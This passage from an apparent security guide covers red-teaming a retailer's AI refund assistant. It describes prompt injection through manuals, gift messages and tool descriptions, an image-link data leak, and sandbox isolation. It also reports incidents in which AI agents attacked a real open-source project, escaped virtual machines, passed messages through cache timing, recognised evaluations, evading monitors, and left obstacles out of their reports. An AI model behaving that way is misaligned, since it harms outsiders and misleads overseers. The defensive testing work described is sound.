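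**Exploration.** On the second day, a tester asks for a refund on a £180 coffee machine. The assistant correctly replies that refunds over £100 need a supervisor's approval. The tester then says that only the water tank is cracked, and the assistant refunds £60. This is also allowed, but the tester wonders whether anything keeps a running total. The tester complains about the milk frother and receives another £60, so the retailer has now paid £120 without approval. In a new conversation, the tester reports two more broken parts and receives £60 for each, bringing the total to £240 for a machine that cost £180.

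Three small weaknesses made this possible. The model accepts each new complaint as true, a new conversation starts without the refund history, and the refund tool checks each request against the price and the approval limit but never adds up earlier refunds. A scan that resets the order before each attempt would miss the problem because the refunds would never accumulate. An evaluator that checks refunds one at a time would pass all four refunds.

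**Confirmation.** The tester repeats the attack on a fresh order, in case earlier tests had left the first one in an odd state. The tester then sends the four requests to the refund tool without the model and gets the same result every time, so the missing total is a code flaw. Finally, the tester holds 20 new conversations to measure how often the attack works through the model. In 14 of them (70%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%), the assistant refunds more than £100 without approval.

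The write-up needs the same details as a scan report, along with the exact messages and the tool's record. It explains that any customer with an order could exploit the flaw without technical skill, which makes it urgent. It should also list what the testers tried without success and what they had no time to try. Otherwise, readers can't tell which parts of the product resisted attack and which parts nobody tested.

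**Conversion into tests.** Chouldechova and colleagues quote Anthropic's view that red teaming is a "qualitative approach" that can come before automated, quantitative tests. The coffee machine gives the retailer three of these:

| Test | What the engineers do | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | Send four £60 requests for the £180 order directly to the tool | The tool asks for approval from the second request on, and never pays more than £180 in total |
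| Assistant | Replay the tester's messages and 20 rewordings, ten times each, over two conversations | No order receives more than £100 without approval |
| Honest customer | Report two broken parts worth £40 each | The assistant refunds both |

For the second test, the engineers need a new evaluator that adds up all refunds on an order. The third test checks that a repair still lets the assistant give a customer more than one refund.

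### How people compare with automated testers

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges from Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. In most of the challenges, users had to get a language model to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least part of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand.

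The gap does not show that a program does better than a person of equal skill and persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. Someone who gave up after three messages counted as a manual failure. People who can write an attack program are probably also better attackers. Of the 347 cases in the automated group, 187 combined programs with manual work. The researchers inferred from the logs who had used automation, partly by using language models. They work for Dreadnode, the company that runs Crucible.

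Two of the attacks illustrate the difference. One automated session sent 614 requests to a chatbot that was hiding a database table called "concessions", and got the contents by asking for "confessions". In another challenge, a person succeeded after only 12 attempts by asking the model to invent a riddle and write out only the answer, which was the secret.

Mulla and colleagues' automated attacks were programs written by people. AI agents can now plan attacks as well as carry them out. *AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) gave models 70 challenges from the same website. Models typically took minutes where people took hours or days. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 challenges, but it is now far behind the best models.

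Lin and colleagues' university test is closer to a real engagement, although the target was an ordinary network, not an AI product. Their agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. The widely quoted cost of $18 an hour is for a different version, which came seventh and had only 55% of its reports confirmed.

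People and agents also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a graphical remote-control page, but ARTEMIS struggled with the graphics and reported minor faults in the page instead. The professionals gave up on an old server whose page modern browsers would not open, but ARTEMIS reached it from the command line and broke in.

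In November 2025, the training company Hack The Box gave the same 36 challenges to human-only teams and to teams using AI agents under human oversight. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026), 958 human-only teams and 120 AI-assisted teams attempted at least one challenge. The AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team solved 32, although the leading AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster. Teams chose whether to use AI, so differences in skill may explain part of the gap. In the company's 2026 contest, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, and choosing between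 people and AI is becoming less realistic.

For the retailer, the most relevant evidence concerns business logic. Yang and colleagues collected 132 real business-logic flaws and removed names and other clues to the software's identity. The best of six AI systems, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23% of its attempts, and 69 of the flaws were not found by any of the six. On a sample of 20 flaws, putting the names back raised the success rate from 21% to 41%, which suggests that the systems relied partly on memorised information about published flaws. The lower rate is a better guide for the retailer, because nobody has published the flaws in its refund rules. But each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5, newer models would probably do better, and no people took the same test.

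Agents can also keep pursuing a bad idea for too long. In Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans*, an agent investigating a real break-in made about 500 tool calls in an hour and found nothing. A person then searched for hidden pages using a much longer list of likely names, and within about five minutes found a management page that accepted the default password. The agent had started from a few pages that someone else had found, which may have misled it.

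The retailer should let AI testers make the first pass, since they are cheap and good at finding known kinds of flaw. Its human testers can then focus on the refund rules, combinations of weaknesses and checking what the AI reported. This checking can take a lot of work. In *AI pentesting in 2026*, a survey of 158 practitioners by the vendor Pentest-Tools.com, 88% of those who had used AI to generate findings said at least some needed significant manual checking.

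### The limits of a manual test

Manual testing is expensive and slow to arrange. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Beginning of the End of Human Penetration Testing*, an opinion piece that favours AI testers, clients typically wait up to six weeks for a test, then pay consultants' rates for six to ten days, plus the report and any retest.

The result also depends heavily on who does the work. The professionals in Lin and colleagues' study scored between 25 and 111 points for the difficulty and severity of the flaws they found. Together they found 49 different flaws, but most were each found by only one or two people. If each tester has a 20% chance of finding a particular flaw, one tester will miss it 80% of the time, and five working independently will all miss it about a third of the time. A clean report from one tester is therefore weak evidence that the product is secure.

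For the same reason, the retailer can't compare two manual tests as it would two runs of a fixed scan. If last year's testers found nine flaws and this year's find three, the assistant may have improved, or the new testers may be worse. AI testers vary too. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four small or older models 100 times each against a server with three vulnerable services. Each model exploited all three in between 25 and 85 of its 100 runs. An outage at one provider cut short 39 runs, but much of the variation had other causes.

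Manual test results also go out of date, some sooner than others. If the provider replaces the model the morning after a test, the refund tool will still lack a total, but the 70% success rate may no longer be right.

### Who should do the testing

When the retailer hires testers, it also sets their scope, pays them and decides who reads the report. A contractor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason not to embarrass the client. Infosecurity Magazine describes an opposite pressure, "pen tester syndrome", in which testers who have found little exaggerate minor issues to give the client something to fix.

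The retailer can reduce both problems by agreeing on severity criteria beforehand, paying the same fee whatever the testers find, and having them report to someone outside the team that built the assistant. It should also publish the scope of the test with any claim about the results. At Microsoft, an internal red team finds risks and product teams fix them. This gives the testers some distance from the product, but outsiders still have to trust Microsoft's choice of what to publish. Some standards recommend independent testers for this reason.

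| Testers | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's own staff | They know the refund rules and can test often | They may share the engineers' assumptions |
| Contractors | They have seen other products fail, and can read the code under a confidentiality agreement | They have little time, and depend on the retailer for their fee |
| Public bounty | Many people with different skills may take part | Nobody has to test anything in particular |

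A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report. Wiz lists bounties of $2,000 to $27,500 for eight real flaws like those in its experiment. AI agents solved Wiz's imitations of seven of these flaws for less than $10 each. Because a bounty can be worth far more than it costs to find a flaw, the retailer should expect a lot of AI-generated reports, many of them wrong. Only 20.3% of the practitioners in Pentest-Tools.com's survey had a process for sorting large numbers of AI-generated findings.

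A bounty is harder to run for behavioural weaknesses, because a strange reply may never recur. The retailer could pay only for attacks that work in, say, three of ten tries on a test copy and cause a harm from a published list. Using a test copy also keeps bounty hunters away from real customers' data. If no reports arrive, the retailer won't know whether the assistant is secure or nobody looked.

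A small retailer should first have its own support staff test the software, because they already know how customers try to get refunds, and then hire contractors to test it before launch. A bug bounty makes sense later, once the easily found flaws are fixed and someone has time to read the reports.

### When to test again

In the Pentest-Tools.com survey, 49.4% of practitioners tested AI systems only when somebody specifically asked. For a product that can pay out money, that is too rarely. There is no interval that suits every product, but a reasonable plan for the retailer is a contracted test once a year and a half-day session with its own staff every three months. It should bring the contracted test forward if:

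- the assistant gets a new tool, wider permissions or a higher refund limit;
- the provider replaces the model with a new generation, or the retailer changes provider;
- the assistant starts to read a new kind of outside content, such as customers' emails;
- the retailer opens the assistant to new users, such as customers in another country;
- an attacker succeeds, or somebody publishes a new kind of attack that might work on it.

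A reworded greeting or a routine library upgrade doesn't justify a manual test, and the automated tests can cover it. Since contractors may need six weeks' notice, the retailer should book them when it plans a large change. If it waits until the change is live, customers will use the new version for weeks before anyone tests it by hand.

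## Testing products that read outside content and take actions

The retailer's assistant reads text from many people besides the customer it is serving, and it can pay out money. Someone can therefore attack it without ever opening the chat window, and a false refund can go through while the assistant's reply looks normal. Tests of such a product have to cover the text it reads and the actions it takes, as well as its replies.

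### Mapping what the assistant can read and do

The engineers start by listing every text that reaches the model and everyone who can write it:

| Text that reaches the model | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| Customer's message | Anyone who opens the chat |
| Supplier's manual | The supplier, or anyone who breaks into its systems |
| Help page | Support staff, who may paste in text from elsewhere |
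| Gift message in an order record | Any customer who places an order |
| Description or result of a tool | Whoever runs the tool |

The gift message is easy to overlook, because engineers tend to think of the order database as internal.

They also list the assistant's actions, which are looking up an order, requesting a refund and sending a reply. A reply counts as an action because it can cause the customer's browser to send data to someone else. If the chat page loads images from any web address, an attacker can try to make the model write an image link that points to the attacker's server and contains the customer's home address. The browser then sends that address to the server when it loads the image.

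The engineers then ask, for each pair of text and action, what would happen if the text's writer controlled the action. A supplier gains little by refunding strangers, but a customer could get a refund by hiding an instruction in a gift message, so gift messages deserve more testing time. Natanzi and Tang point out that an injected instruction can also persist in a product's memory. If the assistant saves notes on customers' accounts, a note from one conversation could change how the assistant acts in another a month later, and a test that ends with the first conversation would miss this.

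### Planting instructions in test documents

Each test combines an honest question with a harmless instruction that the customer did not give:

1. An engineer picks a question that the company documents answer, such as how to descale a kettle.
2. In the test copy, the engineer adds an instruction to the kettle's manual to refund an invented order by £13.47. Every planted text names a different amount, so the refund tool's record shows which text caused a refund.
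3. The scanner asks the question and keeps the same records as in an ordinary scan, along with the tool's response to each request.
4. The scanner asks the same question with a clean copy of the manual, in case the assistant makes mistakes without any attack.
5. It resets the orders and starts the next run.

The instructions should vary in wording and position. One might imitate a change to the refund policy, and another a note from a supervisor. Some should be in places that people don't see. In July 2026, an AI agent hid an instruction in a comment on GitHub, a website where developers share code. The comment addressed AI coding assistants by name. It did not appear on the web page, but programs that read the page's data received it, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

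A model's own account of its work can't replace the tool's record. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Both were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they knew about when reporting their work, according to extracts from the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

### Counting attacks and honest work together

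Suppose the engineers plant 50 texts and test each one 20 times, for a total of 1,000 runs. The application retrieves the planted text in 800 of them. In the other 200, the search returns different passages, so those runs provide no evidence about how the model handles the attack.

The model requests the planted refund in 48 of the 800 runs, or 6%. Dividing by all 1,000 would give 4.8%, which describes the whole application but makes the model look better than it is. The refund tool rejects 45 of the 48 requests because they name another customer's order or ask for more than the customer paid. It pays the other three, which came from gift messages that asked for a small refund on the customer's own order, as the tool allows.

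The engineers now try a filter that deletes anything resembling an instruction from retrieved text, and repeat the whole test:

| Result | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text: correct answer | 184 of 200 (92%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Planted text: refund requested | 48 of 800 (6%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Planted text: refund paid | 3 of 800 (0.4%) | 1 of 800 (0.1%) |
| Planted text: correct answer | 700 of 800 (87.5%) | 560 of 800 (70%) |
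| Planted text: correct answer and no planted refund requested | 672 of 800 (84%) | 556 of 800 (69.5%) |

Without the filter, the attack worked in 48 runs, and in 28 of those (700 minus 672) the customer still got a correct answer. Neither the customer nor anyone reading the chat would have had reason to suspect an attack in those 28 runs.

The filter stops most of the attacks, but it prevents only two payments in 800 runs. It also lowers the assistant's score on clean questions by 17 percentage points, because it deletes many of the legitimate instructions in manuals, such as "hold the button for five seconds". The retailer would probably do better to leave the filter out and restrict the refund tool.

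### Testing permissions without the model

The refund tool's 45 refusals are worth more than the model's low success rate, because they don't depend on the model. To test the tool alone, the engineers assume that an attacker controls the model completely. They write the tool requests that such an attacker would want and send them directly:

| Bad request | What the tool should do |
|---|---|
| Refund another customer's order | Refuse |
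| Refund £150 without approval | Hold the request for a supervisor |
| Refund £150, with "approved by supervisor" in the notes | Hold the request for a supervisor |
| Send the same £40 refund twice | Pay once |
| Look up another customer's address | Refuse |

The first and last tests pass only if the tool takes the customer's identity from the login and ignores any name or account number the model supplies. Otherwise the assistant becomes a confused deputy, the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf.

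Suppose the engineers send 60 bad requests and the tool refuses or holds 58. The two it pays both have "approved by supervisor" in the notes. This is a flaw in the code, which should accept approval only from the supervisor's own account. The supervisor's screen should also show the order and amount from the database, since a misled model could write a misleading summary.

No permission check would have stopped the three refunds triggered by the gift messages, because the customer could have received the same refund honestly. The retailer can still limit the loss by capping the daily total of refunds paid without approval. If the tool pays up to £100 per order without approval, an attack that reached 500 orders in a day could cost £50,000. A cap of £2,000 would prevent most of that loss. The engineers can test the cap by sending requests until the tool stops paying and checking that it stopped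 at exactly £2,000.

### Scanning tool servers and their descriptions

Many products get some of their tools from a tool server, a program that offers functions to AI models over a standard interface such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Suppose the retailer adds a parcel-tracking tool from a courier. The courier's server sends the tool's name, the inputs it accepts and a plain-language description, and the model reads all of this to decide when to use the tool. An attacker who controls the description can therefore instruct the model to, for example, copy the customer's phone number into the tracking request or use the refund tool differently. The refund instruction could work even if the model never calls the tracking tool.

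A tool-server scanner typically downloads the descriptions of a server's tools and searches them for hidden characters, references to other tools and instructions to the model. Some scanners also have a language model read the descriptions. The scanner can also save a hash of each description that the engineers approve and warn them if the description changes, because a server can replace a harmless description with a malicious one after approval.

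The hash check is reliable, but the search for malicious wording is not. Legitimate descriptions also contain instructions for the model, such as "look up the order before calling this tool", so a strict scanner will flag many of them. A tool with a clean description can still return a malicious result when the model calls it, and its code may have ordinary flaws, such as the missing permission checks in LiteLLM, that would not appear in the description.

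Before relying on its scanner, the retailer can test it on 20 malicious descriptions and 20 honest ones written by its engineers. If the scanner flags 15 of the malicious ones and four of the honest ones, it is useful for deciding what a person should read first, but it can't approve a tool by itself. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, advises checking outside tools before deployment and then continuing to monitor how agents use them. For the courier's tool, the engineers should also plant instructions in its test results, as they did in the manuals.

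### A test that reached real people

Testing agents can cause harm, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it was running seven models on simulated company networks, where each agent had to break in and find a protected piece of data. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the model developers' filters against cyberattacks.

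Agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. Most of the actions were part of one long attack, so the action counts are not a good basis for comparing the two models.

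In that attack, Mythos 5 searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found an unrelated software project whose name resembled a keyword from it. The agent concluded that malicious code in the project would reach a machine inside the simulated network. It submitted malicious code along with a genuine bug fix, then used fake accounts to vouch for the code and press the project's maintainer to accept it. This was the same agent that hid instructions for AI assistants in a GitHub comment. A member of the public recognised the code as malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

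AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert, but it had begun on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. AISI found that a mistake in some task prompts had made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means. That explains only part of what happened, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

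In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI later replayed the main attack in a simulation. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In separate runs, they asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered yes more than half the time. Yet after 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

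Five of the other six models in the comparison also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The retailer therefore can't rely on asking its assistant whether it would obey a hidden instruction, and needs to plant one to see what the assistant does.

### Isolating the test

Other companies had similar incidents for different reasons. In four cases that Anthropic investigated, its models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company that built a test environment may not notice such a mistake. Irregular, which runs security tests for AI developers, acknowledges in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some of its environments accidentally had internet access. In a test of an OpenAI model, the target's invented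 name happened to match a real website, which the model then attacked, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

A third kind of failure is an escape. SC Media reports that OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test and reach Hugging Face's systems. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, in *AI agents went rogue again*, that these cases shared a lack of monitoring.

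Each failure suggests a rule for the retailer:

| What went wrong | What the retailer should do |
|---|---|
| AISI's agents had open internet access | Block all outside connections except those the test needs |
| Anthropic's models were online by mistake | Try to reach an outside website from the test machine before each run, and stop if it works |
| An invented name matched a real website | Use web addresses ending in `.test`, which nobody can register |
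| Nobody watched AISI's agents live | Monitor tool calls during the run, with a way to stop it |
| Some of AISI's tasks looked impossible | Have a person complete the task by the intended route first |
| One of AISI's agents left accounts and messages that later agents used | Reset everything between runs, and keep agents apart |

The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) also recommends using passwords and keys that expire quickly and practising the emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The replays of Mythos 5 support that warning because a written prohibition reduced the attacks but did not stop them all.

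If a test needs web pages, engineers can save copies for the agent to read. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI did this on a large scale after the Hugging Face incident and now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI also had its own models attack the new isolation. The models found ways out of the virtual machines, simulated computers meant to contain whatever runs inside them, and passed messages between supposedly separate tasks by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI fixed the flaws, but its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that nobody should rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models.

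The retailer doesn't need all of this to test a customer-service assistant that can only search documents and request refunds. The test copy it already uses for scans, with a short list of permitted connections, is probably enough. An AI penetration tester needs much stricter isolation because, like AISI's agents, it has hacking tools and a goal that rewards breaking in. If the retailer hires a company to run one, it should ask for a record of each run's software version and network settings, because runs that were online can be overlooked later. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of runs that had also been online, including one of its four incidents.

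Before restarting its riskiest tests, AISI tightened network controls, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs the tests. It had resumed most testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In a later post, AISI (2026) explains that the changes follow the principle that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

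### What agent benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing models. AgentDojo, from 2024, set the pattern for prompt injection benchmarks. It gives an agent legitimate tasks in a simulated office, bank or travel agency, plants instructions in what the tools return, and scores whether the agent completes the tasks and whether the attacks succeed. The retailer's planted-text test follows the same design. AgentDojo is now less useful for comparing models because developers have had two years to train against its published attacks.

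Newer benchmarks cover other risks. AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, released in March 2026, tests whether agents can break out of their isolation. Järviniemi and colleagues built another to find out whether the July attack was a one-off. It has 100 simulated scenarios, each of which gives an agent a hacking exercise with a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts. No attacker is involved. The researchers record how far the agent goes towards attacking an outsider, from looking into a third party to trying to deliver malicious code to it:

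| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
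| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring. It mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone ahead. The reasons for stopping come from the models' written reasoning, which may not be accurate, and the researchers treat them as indicative only. The scores come from hacking exercises with the developers' cyber filters switched off, so they don't measure how often a model would misuse a refund tool.

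### When a model recognises the test

A model that detects it is in a test may behave differently from how it would with real customers. The test will overstate the risk if the model treats the people in the scenario as imaginary and does things it would not do to real people, or understate it if the model acts more carefully than usual because it detects that its behaviour is being checked.

Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of both. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were made up, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. The newer Anthropic models attacked far less but raised this possibility much more often, so the researchers could not tell whether they had become better behaved or only better at recognising the test.

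In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models do better because of their training or because they recognise the test. Low attack rates in a replay can't settle this, because a model might recognise the replay too.

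The problem seems to be growing. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects future Astra models to recognise every evaluation unless OpenAI changes course. That prediction goes further than the published results, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

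A pass is weaker evidence when the model may have recognised the test. Suppose none of 300 planted instructions succeeds, which would normally put the true success rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the model recognised the test in 240 of those runs and was more careful as a result, only the other 60 reflect its ordinary behaviour, and the limit rises to about 5%. If it did so in every run, the result sets no limit for ordinary use. Engineers rarely know which of these cases applies. A failed test is harder to dismiss, and Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspected a simulation.

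The retailer can make its tests harder to recognise, which is another reason to mark planted instructions with ordinary amounts like £13.47 rather than a code word or an order number such as TEST-001. The engineers can also base the honest questions on real customer conversations, with personal details removed, and compare how often the assistant requests refunds in tests and in live use. A large difference would be reason to distrust the test results. The direct tests of the refund tool don't have this problem, because its code applies the same checks whether or not the model has recognised a test.

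## Fixing what was found and showing that the fix works

The scans, the manual test and the planted documents revealed more problems than the retailer's engineers can fix this month. The engineers have to decide what to fix first, where in the product to make each repair, and how to tell whether it worked.

### More flaws than fixes

Between January and mid-November 2026, the CVE catalogue gained more than 100,000 flaws, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) takes these figures from VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that has stayed stable.

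Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. Anthropic uses its models to find flaws in open-source software and keeps a public ledger of the results. In early November, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Anthropic's own dashboard (2026) counts every reported flaw for which maintainers later released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. That brings the total to 629 fixes, still only about an eighth of the reports.

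Many of the reports were probably recent and others were wrong, so maintainers are not necessarily ignoring thousands of serious flaws. The ledger grew by 4,613 entries between 8 September and 2 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The maintainer of curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 reports and rated six as low severity, with nine still to assess.

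If the retailer's components contain 200 known flaws and these are typical, attackers will exploit about three of them. Engineers who work through the list in order will therefore spend most of their time on flaws that nobody exploits. Waiting for evidence of attacks before fixing a flaw is also risky. Among the flaws VulnCheck listed as exploited in the first half of 2026, the median delay between publication and exploitation was 80 days, but attackers had exploited 23% of them by the day of publication (Infosecurity Magazine, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, 2026).

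### Deciding what to fix first

Triage means sorting problems by urgency, which depends mainly on whether an attacker's input can reach the faulty code (reachability), whether outsiders can connect to the system (exposure), whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, and how much harm an attack would do (severity).

In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to set deadlines in a similar way. Agencies ask whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether the attack gives them partial or total control. If all four answers point to high risk, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether an attacker has already broken in. The least urgent flaws can wait for the next major upgrade. At one large agency, 1% of flaws fell into the three-day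 group and 60% could wait for the next major upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

The directive doesn't cover flaws that have no patch, as Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) points out, and most behavioural weaknesses have none. The retailer can still ask similar questions about them:

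| Finding | Can an attacker reach it? | Evidence of attacks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway accepts invented access tokens (CVE-2026-59822) | Yes, if the gateway is open to the internet | In CISA's catalogue | Upgrade today and search the logs for intruders |
| Critical flaw in an image library | No, because the assistant never opens images | Attacks on other products | Wait for the next planned upgrade |
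| Refund tool never adds up earlier refunds | Yes, any customer with an order can | None so far | Send repeat refunds to staff today, then repair the tool |
| Gift message triggers a small refund | Yes, any customer can | None so far | Repair this month, since the daily cap limits the loss |

A team that fixed these flaws in order of severity score would get the order wrong. Of the findings that can wait, the flaw in the image library has the highest score, while the flaw in the refund tool has no score because it is in the retailer's own code.

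If the engineers can't upgrade the gateway today, they can take it off the public internet. This can change the deadline under CISA's directive, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The upgrade won't remove an attacker who is already inside or cancel stolen keys. The engineers should replace the gateway's keys if the logs show an intrusion, and search past refunds for orders that customers have already exploited.

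Published attack code is weaker evidence of danger than it looks. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026), a VulnCheck researcher describes fake AI-written exploits as common for well-known flaws. The researcher's team rejects code repositories most often because they contain no exploit. Engineers should run such code on an isolated test copy of the software before letting it change their priorities.

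### Why severity scores fit behavioural weaknesses poorly

Most severity scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor rates factors such as how badly an attack affects the secrecy, accuracy or availability of data by choosing from fixed options, and a formula turns the choices into a score. The basic factors don't include how often an attack works, so a planted instruction that succeeds 6% of the time could get the same score as one that succeeds 1% of the time.

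Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 attacks on language models with CVSS and three other schemes. The attacks ranged from jailbreaks to poisoned training data, but their scores barely differed. The researchers attribute this to scoring factors that were designed for ordinary software and don't describe an attack that changes a model's decisions. However, averaging may also have hidden some differences. Three language models assigned the scores, which the researchers averaged and checked by hand.

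People also disagree about the severity of ordinary flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of its findings critical or high, whereas maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%, according to an analysis quoted by VulnCheck and reported by Cornelißen (2026) in *Glasswing*. The two percentages may cover different flaws, because maintainers don't rate every report.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has proposed a score called AIVSS for AI agents. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), an analysis of a system that lets agents make payments, used version 0.5. That version averages the CVSS score and a second score based on ten factors, including the agent's autonomy, tools and unpredictability. Averaging can make a serious flaw look milder. In one of the paper's examples, a CVSS score of 8.9 became an AIVSS score of 6.3, which implies a score of 3.7 on the agent factors. OWASP released version 0.8 in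 March 2026.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the worst action an agent took on a scale from 0 to 6. An agent scores 0 if it ignores the attack and 6 if it sends private content to an outsider and then deletes the evidence. The grade comes from the record of the agent's actions, so engineers can calculate it with a fixed rule.

This is more useful to the retailer than a single blended score, as long as the report also gives the success rate. A manager who reads "Refunds up to £100 on the attacker's own order, in 12% of attempts" learns what could happen and how easily, which a score of 6.3 doesn't show.

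### Choosing where to make the repair

Engineers can often repair the same weakness in several places:

| Repair | Strength | Speed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower permission | High, because it holds whatever the model does | Hours | Blocks honest uses of that permission |
| Check in the code | High for the cases it covers | Hours or days | Sends some honest requests to staff |
| Filter on text | Moderate, since new wording may get through | Hours or days | Deletes or blocks harmless text |
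| System prompt | Low to moderate | Minutes | May change unrelated answers |
| Retraining | Moderate, across many wordings | Weeks or months | May change any of the model's behaviour |
| Removing a feature | Complete for that feature | Minutes, if there is a switch | Customers lose the feature |

The retailer can't retrain its hosted model. It can report the weakness to the provider, but it has to protect customers in the meantime. For anything involving money or personal data, it should start by changing permissions and code, and treat a new prompt or filter as a temporary measure.

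Some weaknesses can't be fixed by having the code refuse a tool request. If the assistant gives dangerous advice about a frayed cable, for example, there is no tool request to refuse. The engineers can instead change the prompt, filter the reply, or send every question about electrical damage to a person. If none of these works well enough, they may have to stop the assistant from discussing the topic. OWASP similarly expects people to use its scores when deciding whether to limit an agent's features or stop using the agent.

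### Showing that the repair works

Consider the gift message that got a customer a small refund. The engineers can test a repair in six steps:

1. **Reproduce the failure.** They run the exact message 200 times on the current version, and it gets a refund in 24 runs (12%).
2. **Apply one repair to a test copy.** If they also reword the prompt, they won't know which change made the difference.
3. **Repeat the exact case 200 times.** They run the old version again on the same day, in case the provider has changed the model since step 1.
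4. **Try unseen variants.** Someone who hasn't seen the repair writes 40 new messages with the same aim, and the engineers run each one ten times on both versions.
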